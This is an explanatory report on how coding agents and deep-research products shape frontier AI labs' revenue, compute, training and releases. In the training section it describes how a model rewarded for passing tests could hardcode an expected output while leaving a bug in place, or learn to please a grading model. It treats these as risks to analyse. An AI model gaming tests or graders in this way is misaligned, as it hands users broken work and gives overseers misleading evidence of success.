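# Products and research at frontier AI labs: how coding tools and deep-research products affect priorities, safety teams and releases

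## Research laboratories that became product companies

Frontier AI labs are companies that train AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. The best known are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; and Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini. All three began as research organisations and now also build commercial products, including tools that write software and tools that search the web and write reports. People inside and outside the companies disagree about how far these products now determine what the labs train their models to do, how they divide computing power and staff, and when they release new models.

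"Frontier" also has a legal meaning in California. Senate Bill 53, enacted in September 2025 and reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, including any later fine-tuning. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained such a model or started to. Frontier developers that, together with their affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year count as "large" and have heavier duties. The legal threshold stays the same until lawmakers change it, but the everyday meaning of "frontier" changes as the best models improve, so a company can meet the legal definition and still lag well behind the leaders.

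### How the three labs began

DeepMind, the oldest of these laboratories, started in 2010, when many people thought general AI was "a farfetched science fiction technology", as its chief executive Demis Hassabis later put it. Google bought the company in 2014, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google merges its DeepMind and Google Brain AI research groups* (2023), and in April 2023 combined it with Google Brain, its other main AI research group. In Google DeepMind's announcement (2023), Hassabis told staff that the new unit could deliver "AI research and products" to billions of people, and that it needed to work faster. The unit gained a vice president of product on its leadership team and a scientific board to oversee research.

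OpenAI started further from commerce. Its founding statement of December 2015 described a non-profit research company "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" (OpenAI, 2015). The founders said they would strongly encourage researchers to publish and would share any patents with the world. Donors committed $1 billion, of which the founders expected to spend only a tiny fraction in the next few years. Seven years later, OpenAI (2022) still presented ChatGPT as a free "research release", meant to collect users' feedback and show the model's strengths and weaknesses. It soon became what *ChatGPT, the generative AI chatbot, is released* (HISTORY.com Editors, 2025) calls "the fastest growing technology product in history".

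Anthropic never renounced commerce in that way. In announcing its first large funding round, of $124 million, Anthropic (2021) called itself an AI safety and research company and said the money would go to computationally intensive research on making large models steerable, interpretable and robust. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, expected "to concentrate on research in the immediate term" but also spoke of deploying the resulting systems. When it later raised its Series C, Anthropic promised improvements to "our API and chat products".

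In October 2026, Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the US Securities and Exchange Commission requires before a company sells shares to the public. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests with a stated public purpose. The purpose in its charter is the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit.

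Whether a product marks a decline depends on what the lab originally planned. Of the three labs, only OpenAI set out to operate without seeking a financial return, so a product that would depart from its original plan might be consistent with Anthropic's.

### What the labs sell

The simplest product a lab can sell is access to a model, leaving customers to decide what to build with it. A customer's software sends text to the model through an API, a connection between programs, and the customer pays by the token, a fragment of text roughly the length of a short word. *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code*, Anthropic's early 2025 model announcement, lists a price of $3 per million tokens the customer sends and $15 per million the model writes, including those it generates while reasoning before it answers.

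A vertical product is a finished tool for one kind of work. The lab supplies the model, the interface and all the software in between, often as part of a subscription. OpenAI has used the name Codex for both a model and a vertical product. The 2021 Codex was a model that translated plain language into code, as Visual Studio Magazine's *The Return of Codex AI* (2025) explains. OpenAI offered it through its API, and GitHub's coding assistant Copilot ran on it. The 2025 Codex is a tool that OpenAI offers directly to programmers.

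A lab that sells both access to its models and its own products can compete with its customers. When Anthropic introduced Claude Code, its announcement quoted praise for the underlying model from Cursor, Cognition and Replit, which also make coding tools.

Claude Code and the newer Codex are coding agents, products in which a model reads, writes, runs and tests software over many steps with little supervision. OpenAI's *Introducing Codex* (2025) describes how Codex works. The user types a task, and Codex loads a copy of the user's code into an isolated environment on OpenAI's servers. There the model can read and edit files and run commands, including the project's own tests, and it can keep revising until the tests pass. At launch, a task took between one and 30 minutes. When the task is finished, the user gets the changed code with logs of what the agent did, and decides whether to accept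 it.

One of OpenAI's examples is a bug report from Astropy, a software library for astronomers. The bug is in a function that works out which outputs of a mathematical model depend on which inputs. The function gave correct answers for simple combinations of models, but when a user nested one combined model inside another, it wrongly reported that independent parts depended on each other. The user pastes in the report and asks for a fix, and the agent has to find the faulty code, change it and test the result. Claude Code does the same kind of work from the programmer's own terminal, the window for typing commands.

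In a deep-research product, a model searches and reads many sources over minutes or hours, then writes a cited report. Despite the name, these products are unrelated to the labs' own research programmes. Citron (2024), in *Try Deep Research and our new experimental model in Gemini*, gave the example of a graduate student preparing a presentation on the sensors in self-driving vehicles. The student enters a question, and Gemini drafts a research plan for the student to revise or approve. The model then searches, reads, and starts new searches based on what it has found, repeating this several times. After a few minutes it produces a report with links to its sources.

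OpenAI's deep research tool took five to 30 minutes per report at launch. In *Introducing deep research* (2025), OpenAI also linked the tool to its scientific ambitions, arguing that a system must be able to synthesise existing knowledge before it can create new knowledge.

The main launches ran as follows:

- 30 November 2022: OpenAI releases ChatGPT.
- 11 December 2024: Google adds Deep Research to the paid version of Gemini.
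- 2 February 2025: OpenAI adds its own deep research to ChatGPT, at first for subscribers to the Pro plan.
- 24 February 2025: Anthropic releases Claude Code, a date that the programmer Simon Willison (2025) recorded in *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code*.
- April 2025: OpenAI releases Codex CLI, a small open-source coding agent for the terminal.
- 16 May 2025: OpenAI releases Codex, the agent that works on its own servers.

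The next entry after ChatGPT came two years later, and then five launches fell within about five months. The labs called ChatGPT, Claude Code and Codex "research previews". The label reflected more than unfinished software, because these launches brought in research data as well as customers from the start. Anthropic, for example, wrote that its goal with Claude Code was to learn how developers use Claude for coding, to inform future models.

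### Two kinds of number

Arguments about the labs lean heavily on figures for revenue and for computing power, and both are easy to misread.

The revenue figures that labs announce are usually run-rate revenue, which is recent revenue scaled up to a year, typically the latest month's multiplied by twelve. Willison (2026) collected Anthropic's announcements, in which the run-rate rose from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $47 billion in May 2026. Anthropic had not earned $47 billion over a year, because a fast-growing company's run-rate is much higher than its revenue over the past twelve months. If monthly sales climb evenly from $1 billion in January to $4 billion in December, the company earns $30 billion that year, but its December run-rate is $48 billion.

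Anthropic annualizes its revenue in two parts, according to a person familiar with the matter cited by Karen Kwok of Reuters Breakingviews, a financial commentary service (quoted in Willison, 2026). It takes the last 28 days of sales to customers who pay by usage, multiplies them by 13 to cover 364 days, and adds one month of subscriptions multiplied by 12. For example, $1 billion of usage sales and $500 million of subscriptions would give $13 billion plus $6 billion, or $19 billion.

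Because the run-rate multiplies one month's revenue by twelve, a customer's accidental overspending can inflate it. An AI consultant told Axios that a client had spent half a billion dollars on Claude in one month after failing to cap its employees' use. Willison pointed out that this bill alone would add $6 billion to the run-rate.

AI labs use computing power, or compute, in two ways. Serving compute, also known as inference compute, answers customers' requests, and R&D compute goes to experiments and training models. Some products need far more serving compute than others. OpenAI described deep research as very compute intensive, with queries that run longer using more compute, and at first limited Pro subscribers to 100 queries a month.

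R&D compute covers all experiments and training, whether or not the work is aimed at a product. For example, Codex launched on codex-1, a version of OpenAI's o3 model that the company had trained further on real coding tasks, and the compute for that training counts as R&D. Exploratory research, which a lab chooses for what it might reveal rather than for a planned product or the next model release, is only one part of the R&D total. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that serving customers took less than a third of Anthropic's $8.9 billion compute bill for the first half of 2026, but that figure doesn't show how much of the rest was exploratory.

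### What it would mean for products to dominate

"Dominate" is too loose a word to check against evidence. Five measures make it more exact.

- Share of revenue: how much of a lab's income comes from its products, and how much from coding agents and deep-research products in particular.
- Share of computing power: how much goes to serving customers, how much to training and experiments for products, and how much to exploratory research.
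- Assignment of staff and leaders' attention: which teams grow or shrink, and whether researchers have to drop their own projects when a product falls behind a rival's.
- Choice of what models are trained to do: whether a lab picks training tasks because customers will pay for the resulting skill or for some other reason.
- Control of release dates: whether a commercial deadline can override a researcher or safety tester who wants more time.

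SB 53 already requires a large frontier developer to publish a safety framework describing which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. The developer must also publish a summary of its risk assessments by the day it releases a new frontier model. It can do this in a system card, the document in which a lab reports a model's safety tests and known risks. The law does not set how long testing must last, so a lab could shorten it to meet a launch date.

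The measures can give different results. A lab might earn nearly all its money from a coding agent and still use most of its computing power for exploratory work. Revenue shows how much a lab depends on its products, which gives it a motive to favour them. Only the other four measures can show whether it acts on that motive. The best evidence comes from cases where a product and a research or safety aim needed the same chips, staff or time, and the lab had to put one first.

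There are three main positions on how products and research relate.

One concern is that products crowd out research, because a lab with customers and shareholders to satisfy will move people and computing power towards whatever sells. In *Anthropic's Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI*, the advisory firm Forrester expects a stock-market listing to force Anthropic to choose between its innovation plans and results for investors.

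Others argue that products pay for research. Frontier models now cost far more than donors could cover, so labs use sales revenue, and the investment it attracts, to pay for the chips and salaries behind research that no customer ordered.

The remaining view is that research and product work have merged for coding agents, because a tool that writes software also helps build the next model. Anthropic presented Claude Code to customers as the same tools it uses to improve Claude. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads the company's core business plan as "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI.

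## How much revenue and use the products bring

Between the end of 2025 and the end of October 2026, Anthropic's run-rate revenue rose from about $9 billion to about $81 billion. OpenAI's rose from just over $20 billion to about $50 billion by the end of September, and has stayed there. Coding agents brought in a good part of the increase, but the two companies have published very little about them separately, so their share has to be calculated from one official figure and a few outside estimates. Revenue from Google DeepMind's models is harder to isolate because its parent company also sells advertising and cloud services.

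### Run-rate and earned revenue

Anthropic announced run-rate revenue of $14 billion in February 2026, $30 billion in April and more than $47 billion in May. You and Bye (2026), in *An update on AI's most important number*, cite a press report that it reached $65 billion by the end of July. Anthropic itself disclosed the later figures as it prepared to list its shares. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026) cites a securities filing for the $81 billion run-rate at the end of October. That was $10 billion more than a month earlier, according to 钛媒体's *Anthropic：截至今年10月底，年化营收约为810亿美元* (2026), which puts the September figure at about $71 billion.

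OpenAI is still private, and many of its figures become public through leaks. Its revenue run-rate had passed $20 billion by the end of 2025, according to *Codex开始“反杀”Claude Code了吗？* (2026) on the Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅网). You and Bye put it at over $40 billion in August, and 凤凰网's *OpenAI季度营收首次达到100亿美元* (2026), which draws on Bloomberg and the Wall Street Journal, puts it at about $50 billion at the end of September. It had barely moved by November, when it was about 20% below internal expectations, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Forlini's *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (2026). That shortfall implies a target of roughly $62 billion.

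| Date | Anthropic's run-rate | OpenAI's run-rate |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | about $9bn (company) | over $20bn (company) |
| February 2026 | $14bn (company) | – |
| April 2026 | $30bn (company) | – |
| May 2026 | over $47bn (company) | – |
| July–August 2026 | $65bn, end of July (press) | over $40bn, August (company) |
| End of September 2026 | about $71bn (company) | about $50bn (press) |
| End of October 2026 | about $81bn (filing) | – |
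| End of November 2026 | – | about $50bn (press) |

*OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) describes a calculation much like Anthropic's, in which OpenAI adds its income from active subscriptions to a year's worth of projected usage. OpenAI declined to tell Fortune how it does the calculation.

Earned revenue is a firmer measure than run-rate. Anthropic took in $4.6 billion in 2025, according to Sacra's *Anthropic*, a company profile that draws on the S-1. That is about half its run-rate at the end of the year. Revenue rose to $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, from $1.2 billion in the first half of 2025, according to S-1 figures reported by Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*. An amended filing added third-quarter revenue, which was higher than that of the first two quarters combined.

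| Quarter of 2026 | Anthropic's revenue | OpenAI's revenue |
|---|---|---|
| First | $4.7bn | about $5.7bn (worked back from the second) |
| Second | $11.6bn | $6.7bn |
| Third | $17.0bn | $10bn |

OpenAI's second-quarter revenue figure, 18% above the first quarter's, comes from PYMNTS's *Anthropic Beats OpenAI in Revenue for First Time* (2026), which cites the Wall Street Journal. The third-quarter figure comes from an unnamed Bloomberg source cited in The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026).

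Anthropic's revenue growth slowed from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*), and the company warned in its latest filing that growth may slow sharply (Ehsan, 2026, *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped*). Slower growth also narrows the gap between annualized quarterly revenue and the run-rate. Four times the third quarter's revenue is $68 billion, compared with a run-rate of $71 billion at the end of September.

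OpenAI's quarterly revenue can still grow while its run-rate is flat, as it has been this autumn, because quarterly revenue lags the run-rate. If the run-rate stays at $50 billion through December, the fourth quarter will bring in about $12.5 billion, 25% more than the third.

Anthropic and OpenAI count revenue differently, which makes Anthropic's look larger by comparison. When a customer buys Claude through a cloud company such as Amazon, Anthropic counts the whole sale as revenue, while OpenAI counts only its share of some partner sales. If a customer spent $100 and the cloud company kept $20, Anthropic's method would record $100 and OpenAI's $80. Futurum's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* argues that this inflates Anthropic's headline figures.

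The share of sales that cloud companies keep probably does not explain Anthropic's revenue lead over OpenAI. Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue, or about $8.5 billion of the third quarter's $17 billion, passes through cloud marketplaces. The cloud companies would have to keep more than 80% of that to account for the $7 billion gap.

### The share that comes from coding

Claude Code's annualized revenue passed $2.5 billion in February 2026, according to Anthropic, less than a year after the product's general release. That was about 18% of the company's annualized total of $14 billion. SiliconANGLE (2026) counts the product's rapid growth among the main contributors to the company's growth.

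Later figures are estimates. TickerTrends, a data-tracking firm, extends that official number with its own data. Its estimate for 10 August, reported by 虎嗅网, was $15.1 billion, about 23% of the $65 billion reported for the end of July. Its estimate for the end of March, just over $6 billion, is about 20% of the $30 billion that Anthropic announced in April. These estimates suggest that Claude Code brings in roughly a fifth to a quarter of Anthropic's revenue, though the dates don't match exactly and an error in the tracker's method would affect every month's figure.

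Based on the same series, most of Anthropic's growth in early summer appears to have come from outside Claude Code. The company's total run-rate rose by about $18 billion between the end of May and the end of July. The tracker's figure for Claude Code rose by less than $5 billion over a longer period, from the end of April to late July.

Some of that other revenue also comes from coding. Cursor, Cognition and GitHub Copilot all buy access to Claude through the API and resell it in their own programming tools. A programmer who uses Claude in Cursor adds to Anthropic's coding revenue but not to Claude Code's. Menlo Ventures (2025), a venture-capital firm, listed the labs' APIs first among the AI products with the highest recurring revenue.

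How much this adds is uncertain, but it can be roughly bounded. Menlo's 2026 market report puts spending on independent coding companies at $10.1 billion, according to a summary by Rojas (2026), *Enterprise coding spending reached $34 billion this year*. If those companies passed all of it to Anthropic, coding would bring Anthropic about $25 billion, or 39% of its $65 billion run-rate. In practice they also pay staff and buy other models. Cursor, for example, built its Composer 2.5 model on one from the Chinese company Moonshot, according to Sacra. The calculation also leaves out companies that use the API directly to build their own coding systems. For coding to reach half of Anthropic's revenue, both groups together would need to bring in about $17 billion on top of Claude Code. That isn't impossible, but nobody has published evidence for it.

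Claims that coding makes up 50% or 60% of Anthropic's revenue may come from a figure for spending across all AI suppliers. SaaStr's *So why are we talking so much about Cursor, Claude Code, etc?* quotes Menlo's finding that coding took 55% of "departmental AI spend" in 2025, or $4 billion. Departmental AI spend is what companies spent on AI tools for particular departments, such as engineering and marketing. Dubach's *Reconciling Enterprise AI Revenue* cites Menlo's estimate that total US business spending on generative AI was $37 billion that year, which makes coding's share of the total 11%.

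Another 55% figure in Menlo's 2026 report is Anthropic's share of what businesses spend on model APIs for all purposes, from programming to customer service.

The S-1's main revenue split is by method of payment, so it does not isolate coding revenue. Customers who pay by usage supplied 79% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and subscribers supplied 21%. People can run Claude Code either way, so both shares include coding revenue. People also use coding agents for work other than coding. By June, about 20% of Codex users were analysts, marketers, designers and other office workers, and their number was growing more than three times as fast as the number of developers.

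The evidence for OpenAI is weaker still. TickerTrends had no official figure for Codex, so it estimated OpenAI's revenue from businesses and assumed that 45% of it came from Codex. That gave $8.8 billion, or about 22% of a $40 billion run-rate. If the assumed share were 30%, Codex would account for about 15% of OpenAI's revenue, and if it were 60%, about 29%. The assumption also undermines the tracker's growth rate for Codex, 20.8% over four weeks. Because the share is fixed at 45%, any growth in the estimate of OpenAI's business revenue is counted as growth in Codex, regardless of what customers bought.

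### Market surveys and the firms behind them

Estimates of the coding market differ widely, and some come from firms that have invested in the labs. Menlo Ventures, which discloses in its report that it is an investor in Anthropic, surveyed nearly 400 people who make AI spending decisions at US companies and combined their answers with its own bottom-up analysis. It estimated business spending on AI coding tools at $34.0 billion in 2026, up 7.7-fold in a year, or 44% of all business spending on AI applications. Claude Code and Codex together accounted for $24.0 billion of that, up from about $1 billion in 2025.

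That total almost exactly matches the sum of TickerTrends' estimates for the two products. The match is weak evidence that the figures are accurate, because TickerTrends' sum is a run-rate from August and part of it depends on the 45% assumption, while Menlo presents its figure as spending for the year.

Gartner, which sells research and advice to technology buyers, gives a much lower estimate in *Leading in Enterprise AI Coding Agents Requires More Than Product Momentum*. It valued the market for business coding agents at $9.8 billion to $11.0 billion a year as of April 2026, while TickerTrends estimated that Claude Code alone had passed $10 billion by the end of that month. The two firms were probably measuring different things, since Claude Code is unlikely to have been nearly the entire market when Codex and Cursor were also selling. Gartner's definition of a business product may exclude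 the many developers who pay for their own subscriptions.

Andreessen Horowitz, a venture-capital firm that has invested in OpenAI, surveyed large companies and found that GitHub Copilot was still the leading coding product. It also found that 65% of companies preferred established suppliers where they had the choice. This is hard to reconcile with Menlo's figures, which show two labs taking 70% of the money. The difference may be partly due to which companies were surveyed, since the largest firms buy a lot of software from Microsoft, GitHub's owner. A company that chooses Copilot may also still be paying for Claude indirectly.

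Coding ranks first in the surveys, though they differ on suppliers. A separate a16z analysis of business adoption put coding ahead of customer support and search by nearly a factor of ten.

Counting finished work avoids the problem of asking buyers, but it has its own limits. Amplifying's *State of the Coding Agent Market* (2026) examined code on the public part of GitHub, the largest site for sharing software, and could attribute 225.8 million pieces of work to AI agents by 1 December. Claude Code produced 83% of them. Its lead is probably smaller than this suggests, because Amplifying counts Codex's output in pull requests, each of which can bundle many changes. The count also excludes private company code, where much of the revenue comes from.

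### How many people use coding agents

Codex had more than 5 million weekly users at the start of June 2026. OpenAI announced about 10 million on 21 July and about 20 million in August. The product's head attributed the 20 million to Codex, but in internal data obtained by CNBC, the total covered users of OpenAI's coding and work agents. The July figure already included users of ChatGPT Work, a related agent for long office tasks that shares an allowance with Codex. OpenAI was therefore widening the category while the number grew, and fewer than 20 million people use Codex to write software, though how many fewer is unknown.

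Claude Code's revenue grew much more slowly that summer than in the spring. TickerTrends estimated that it rose 5.2% in the four weeks to 10 August compared with the previous four, a rate that would still nearly double revenue in a year. The article in 虎嗅网 suggests that Claude Code had already won over most of the programmers who were easiest to attract. Its users spent about 20 hours a week on it on average, according to Anthropic's own research in June.

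Comparisons between the two products often set Codex's users against Claude Code's revenue, but user numbers and revenue don't always rise together. OpenAI can offer Codex to ChatGPT's users, whom Sacra puts at more than a billion a week, and many of them will try it without going on to spend heavily. A relatively small number of large customers matter more to a lab's budget. About 11,900 customers each brought Anthropic at least $100,000 in the year to September, and together they supplied 74% of its revenue. There were 950 such customers a year earlier, according to *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026).

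### Deep research

The revenue figures show almost nothing about how much deep-research products earn. Anthropic mainly divides its revenue into usage and subscriptions, and OpenAI's reportedly comes about half from businesses and half from consumers. Neither breakdown lists deep research separately. Google and OpenAI both launched their versions as features of paid plans, so a subscriber's monthly fee covers deep research along with ordinary chat and the plan's other features.

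Totals for broader categories give only loose upper limits on deep research's revenue and use. Menlo estimates that businesses spent $25.0 billion on AI chatbots in 2026, the category that would most naturally include their spending on deep research. ChatGPT has a billion weekly users and the Gemini app has a billion monthly users, but most of them may never have tried the feature. Deep research could also bring in revenue by persuading people to subscribe or to stay, but outsiders can't see that effect in the labs' accounts. Public numbers therefore support the commercial case for giving coding agents priority, while any similar case for deep research depends on the labs' private data.

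### Prices, complaints and switching

Businesses began to object to their AI bills in 2026. In June, shortly after Anthropic filed confidentially to go public, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman called concern over costs "the most fair criticism of AI so far", according to Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO*. The consulting firm Bain had surveyed nearly 1,000 companies, and 40% reported cost savings from AI of less than 10%. An early investor in Anthropic told Axios that companies were realizing how much they spend on Claude.

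Among more than 200 companies tracked by the analytics firm Weave, the cost of Claude Code per user more than doubled in the first half of the year while the number of active users tripled, so total spending must have risen more than sixfold. An agent can call the model many times for one task, so a company's bill can rise even if no new employees start using the tool.

OpenAI responded with steep price cuts, and Anthropic's prices have come down too. For Sonnet 5.5, Anthropic charges $2 for every million tokens a customer sends and $10 for every million the model writes, a third less than it charged for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025. Customers have to use 50% more tokens to make up for a cut of that size, and so far their use has grown by far more than that. Anthropic estimated that lower prices and contractual discounts reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and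 third quarters. Revenue still rose by $5.4 billion, about a tenth less than it would have risen otherwise, assuming customers would have used as much at the old prices.

Companies kept spending despite the complaints, but they had a reason to consider other suppliers. Rippling, which makes human-resources software, is the clearest example. In May, Anthropic's models did 57% of the coding work for hundreds of Rippling engineers, and OpenAI's did 16%. The Information's *Anthropic’s Margin is OpenAI’s Opportunity* reports that OpenAI's models have since overtaken Anthropic's at Rippling, and attributes the change to OpenAI's lower prices.

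API customers may leave a lab over competition as well as price. A lab that releases a product for a specific industry can therefore lose some of its existing API revenue. Spellbook, which sells contract-review software, moved much of its model spending to OpenAI after Anthropic released Claude for Legal, a competing product.

There is also evidence of loyalty. The Information interviewed several companies in July and found many engineers unwilling to give up Claude Code even as it became more expensive. At one of them, the software firm Workato, Claude Code accounted for 80% of AI coding use and Codex for 20%. Rojas argues that switching becomes difficult once a team has built its reviews and tests around one model. Rippling's experience suggests that companies will often switch anyway when the savings are large, though Rippling is only one company.

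Contracts do little to keep customers. At the end of September, Anthropic had $13.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come, a little over two months' worth at its run-rate, while its own commitments to buy computing power run for years. Five customers supplied about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, so a few decisions like Rippling's by much larger buyers would quickly affect its reported revenue.

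Anthropic estimated that 5% to 7% of its revenue in those nine months came from customers who were violating its usage policies or commercial terms. To enforce those rules fully, it would have to give up that revenue, which is between $1.7 billion and $2.3 billion.

### What the growth depends on

You and Bye distinguish two sources of revenue growth: diffusion, in which more people and companies take up what existing models can do, and progress, in which better models do work that nobody could sell before. They suggest that coding agents became capable enough for this second kind of growth around the release of Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025, much as ChatGPT turned a niche technology into a mass product three years earlier. If models stopped improving, they expect revenue would still grow for a while through diffusion.

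The source of revenue growth matters to the argument over whether products crowd out research. If growth came mainly from diffusion, a lab could move researchers into sales and product work and lose little revenue for some time, but if it comes from progress, neglecting research soon costs the lab money.

OpenAI's second half of 2026 suggests that better models bring in more revenue. Revenue jumped nearly 50% in the third quarter, after new models arrived in July, and The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* attributes the rise to demand for those models and for business products. OpenAI then released GPT-6.2, which several early testers disliked. One of them advised programmers to use Claude Opus 5.5 instead. Customers stopped increasing their spending, and the revenue run-rate went flat. The comparison is imperfect because price cuts also helped the third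 quarter and competitors released strong models in the autumn. Even so, a disappointing model seems to have hurt OpenAI's sales within about two months.

Revenue from these products gives a lab a strong commercial reason to keep funding research, but mainly research that will make the next model better at work customers already pay for. It gives the lab much less reason to fund exploratory research with no deadline.

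## How coding and deep-research products shape what models are trained to do

A product that earns a lot of money can influence its underlying model through the choice of training tasks. Coding agents and deep-research products both depend on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times, a program scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The scoring has to be automatic because there are too many attempts for people to mark. Each task comes in a training environment, which supplies the files and tools the model needs and the scoring method.

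A product can then steer training in five steps:

1. Customers pay for a kind of work, such as fixing bugs, that a program can check.
2. The lab turns examples of that work into training environments.
3. Training rewards the model for passing the checks.
4. The product gets better at the work, and more people pay for it.
5. Revenue shows which work is worth more training, and records of use show where the model still fails. The lab builds its next environments around those failures.

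The labs' launch accounts cover the environments and rewards in some detail. They are much vaguer about how customers' failures become new training tasks.

### Coding agents and passing tests

OpenAI trained codex-1, the model behind the 2025 Codex agent, to run a project's tests repeatedly until they passed. The Astropy bug that OpenAI used to demonstrate the agent could serve as a training task, though OpenAI hasn't said whether it trained on it. The faulty function returns a table of true and false values, which a test can check. For the nested model in the bug report, six of the table's 16 cells should be true, but the function returned eight.

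A test can run the function on that model and pass only if all 16 cells are correct. An AI model in training would read the library's code, edit it, run the tests and try again. The attempt would earn a reward of, say, 1 if the final version passed every test, and 0 otherwise. Over many attempts at many bugs, training would strengthen habits that led to passing, such as reproducing a bug before editing anything.

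The same score would also reward a model for a bad fix, such as adding a line that returns the right table for this one combination while leaving the real fault in place. More tests would catch this, but tests only cover the cases someone thought to include.

OpenAI described matching human coding preferences and standards as a primary goal of codex-1's training, so it evidently didn't think passing tests was enough. It reported that codex-1 wrote cleaner changes than o3, the general model it came from, but didn't explain how it scored cleanliness. Cisco, an early "design partner" and prospective user, tried Codex on its own products and sent OpenAI feedback. OpenAI also tested the model on a set of tasks from its own engineers' work.

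Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, separates two meanings of good code, that it works and that another engineer can understand it and build on it. Models have improved very quickly at writing code that works, which a program can check. On SWE-bench, a benchmark that supplies a real bug report and scores the fix with the project's own tests, their scores rose from the low single digits to near the maximum in two years. Readability improved more slowly. Many Anthropic employees thought Claude's code was still worse than their colleagues' in late 2025 and about as good by mid-2026, though they didn't all agree.

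Code that passes its tests can also fail once customers are using it. Anthropic examined the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, its chat service, and found that an automated Claude reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs. All of the bugs it examined had got past whatever checks Anthropic used at the time.

### Deep research and checkable answers

OpenAI's deep research tool began as a product idea. In early 2024, OpenAI's researchers were having success with models that reason before they answer, mostly in mathematics and science, where answers are easy to check. In Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s Deep Research Team on Why End-to-End Training is the Future*, Isa Fulford, one of the product's leads, recalls noticing with a few colleagues how many people do work that requires a lot of online reading. They decided to apply the same training methods to that work.

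According to Sequoia Capital's *How OpenAI Built its Groundbreaking Deep Research Product ft. Isa Fulford*, the deep research team began by prompting existing models, without training any, to produce a demo of what the product might look like. They used the demo to win support inside OpenAI, and created browsing tasks for reinforcement learning only after that. Browsing also appealed to them because an agent that only reads raises fewer safety problems than one that acts. The planned product therefore determined the training tasks, while the training method came from earlier research in other subjects.

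OpenAI explained in the product's system card that the tasks ranged from questions with a known answer to open-ended requests. Questions with a known answer are easier to score, and Fulford recounted a user's question of that form, about an Austrian general at the time of a particular death in battle. ChatGPT had answered it wrongly, the user found the correct answer in a public library, and deep research later got it right.

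In training, a model given a question with a known answer would search, open pages, drop the unhelpful ones and follow up names and dates until it had an answer. A second model would compare that answer with the known one, reasoning before it gave a grade. Because the grade is for the response, the first model has to learn which searches are useful.

Fulford and the other product lead, Josh Tobin, contrasted this with a common way of building agents, in which programmers lay out a sequence of steps and call a language model at some of them. Tobin had tried that at a startup and found that it worked for prototypes but soon broke down, because nobody could anticipate every situation the agent would face. His rule for training was "you get what you optimize for", and the team optimised for the kinds of tasks users bring.

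Grading a model against known answers is less reliable when the model can search the web, because it may find the answers there. OpenAI discovered that the answers to GAIA, a public test of real-world questions, had leaked widely online, and it blocked several websites to keep its evaluation fair.

Most customers want a report, which has no single right answer. For open-ended tasks, OpenAI used rubrics, which are lists of criteria, and again had a model grade the answers. A rubric for a market study might require the five largest companies, their sales and a source for each figure. A report could meet all these criteria and still rely on a rumour, or leave out a company that the rubric's writer had never heard of. Training also risks teaching the model to write whatever the grading model scores highly.

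At launch, OpenAI admitted that deep research sometimes invented facts, struggled to tell authoritative sources from rumours, and often failed to convey uncertainty. The way answers are scored in training may contribute to the last problem. If a correct guess earns the same reward as a well-supported answer, training doesn't encourage the model to express doubt. Scoring can't fully explain the invented facts, though, because OpenAI found that its ordinary chat models invented them more often.

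OpenAI also estimated the economic value of the expert-level tasks in one of its internal tests. The product's success rate correlated more closely with a task's estimated value than with the hours a person would need to do it. A lab with such estimates can see which improvements would be worth the most to customers.

### From users back to training

Public evidence is thinnest on how product use feeds into the next round of training. Fulford said the most surprising use of deep research was coding, which neither lead had considered. They learned of it from posts on Twitter and other feedback. Such feedback can suggest what to train next, but it is far less systematic than turning customers' failed sessions into training tasks.

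The labs can study their own employees' use much more closely. Anthropic uses a Claude model to grade Claude Code sessions. A session counts as successful if the agent clearly finished the task without needing correction. On the most open-ended tasks, the success rate reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months.

In another study, Anthropic reviewed its researchers' sessions from January to March 2026 and found 129 moments when the researcher had taken a wrong turn. It showed various Claude models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. A separate Claude, which could see how the session had ended, compared each suggestion with the researcher's own choice. It preferred the suggestion from Mythos Preview, Anthropic's best model at the time, in 64% of cases, and the one from Opus 4.5, the best model the previous November, in 51%.

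Both studies turn everyday work into scored tests. Anthropic presented the tests as measurements and didn't describe training on them, but a scored test has most of the parts of a training environment. A lab that uses its own coding agent for daily work therefore also collects possible training material.

### Whether product and research have merged

Whether coding agents remove the conflict between products and research depends on how much they speed up the lab's own work. Some forecasters already link sales to research progress. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) uses revenue as one way to predict when AI will automate coding.

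Anthropic's own figures give the argument a good deal of support. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from a low single-digit percentage before Claude Code launched in February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. In a March poll of 130 employees from its research teams, the median estimate was that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without AI.

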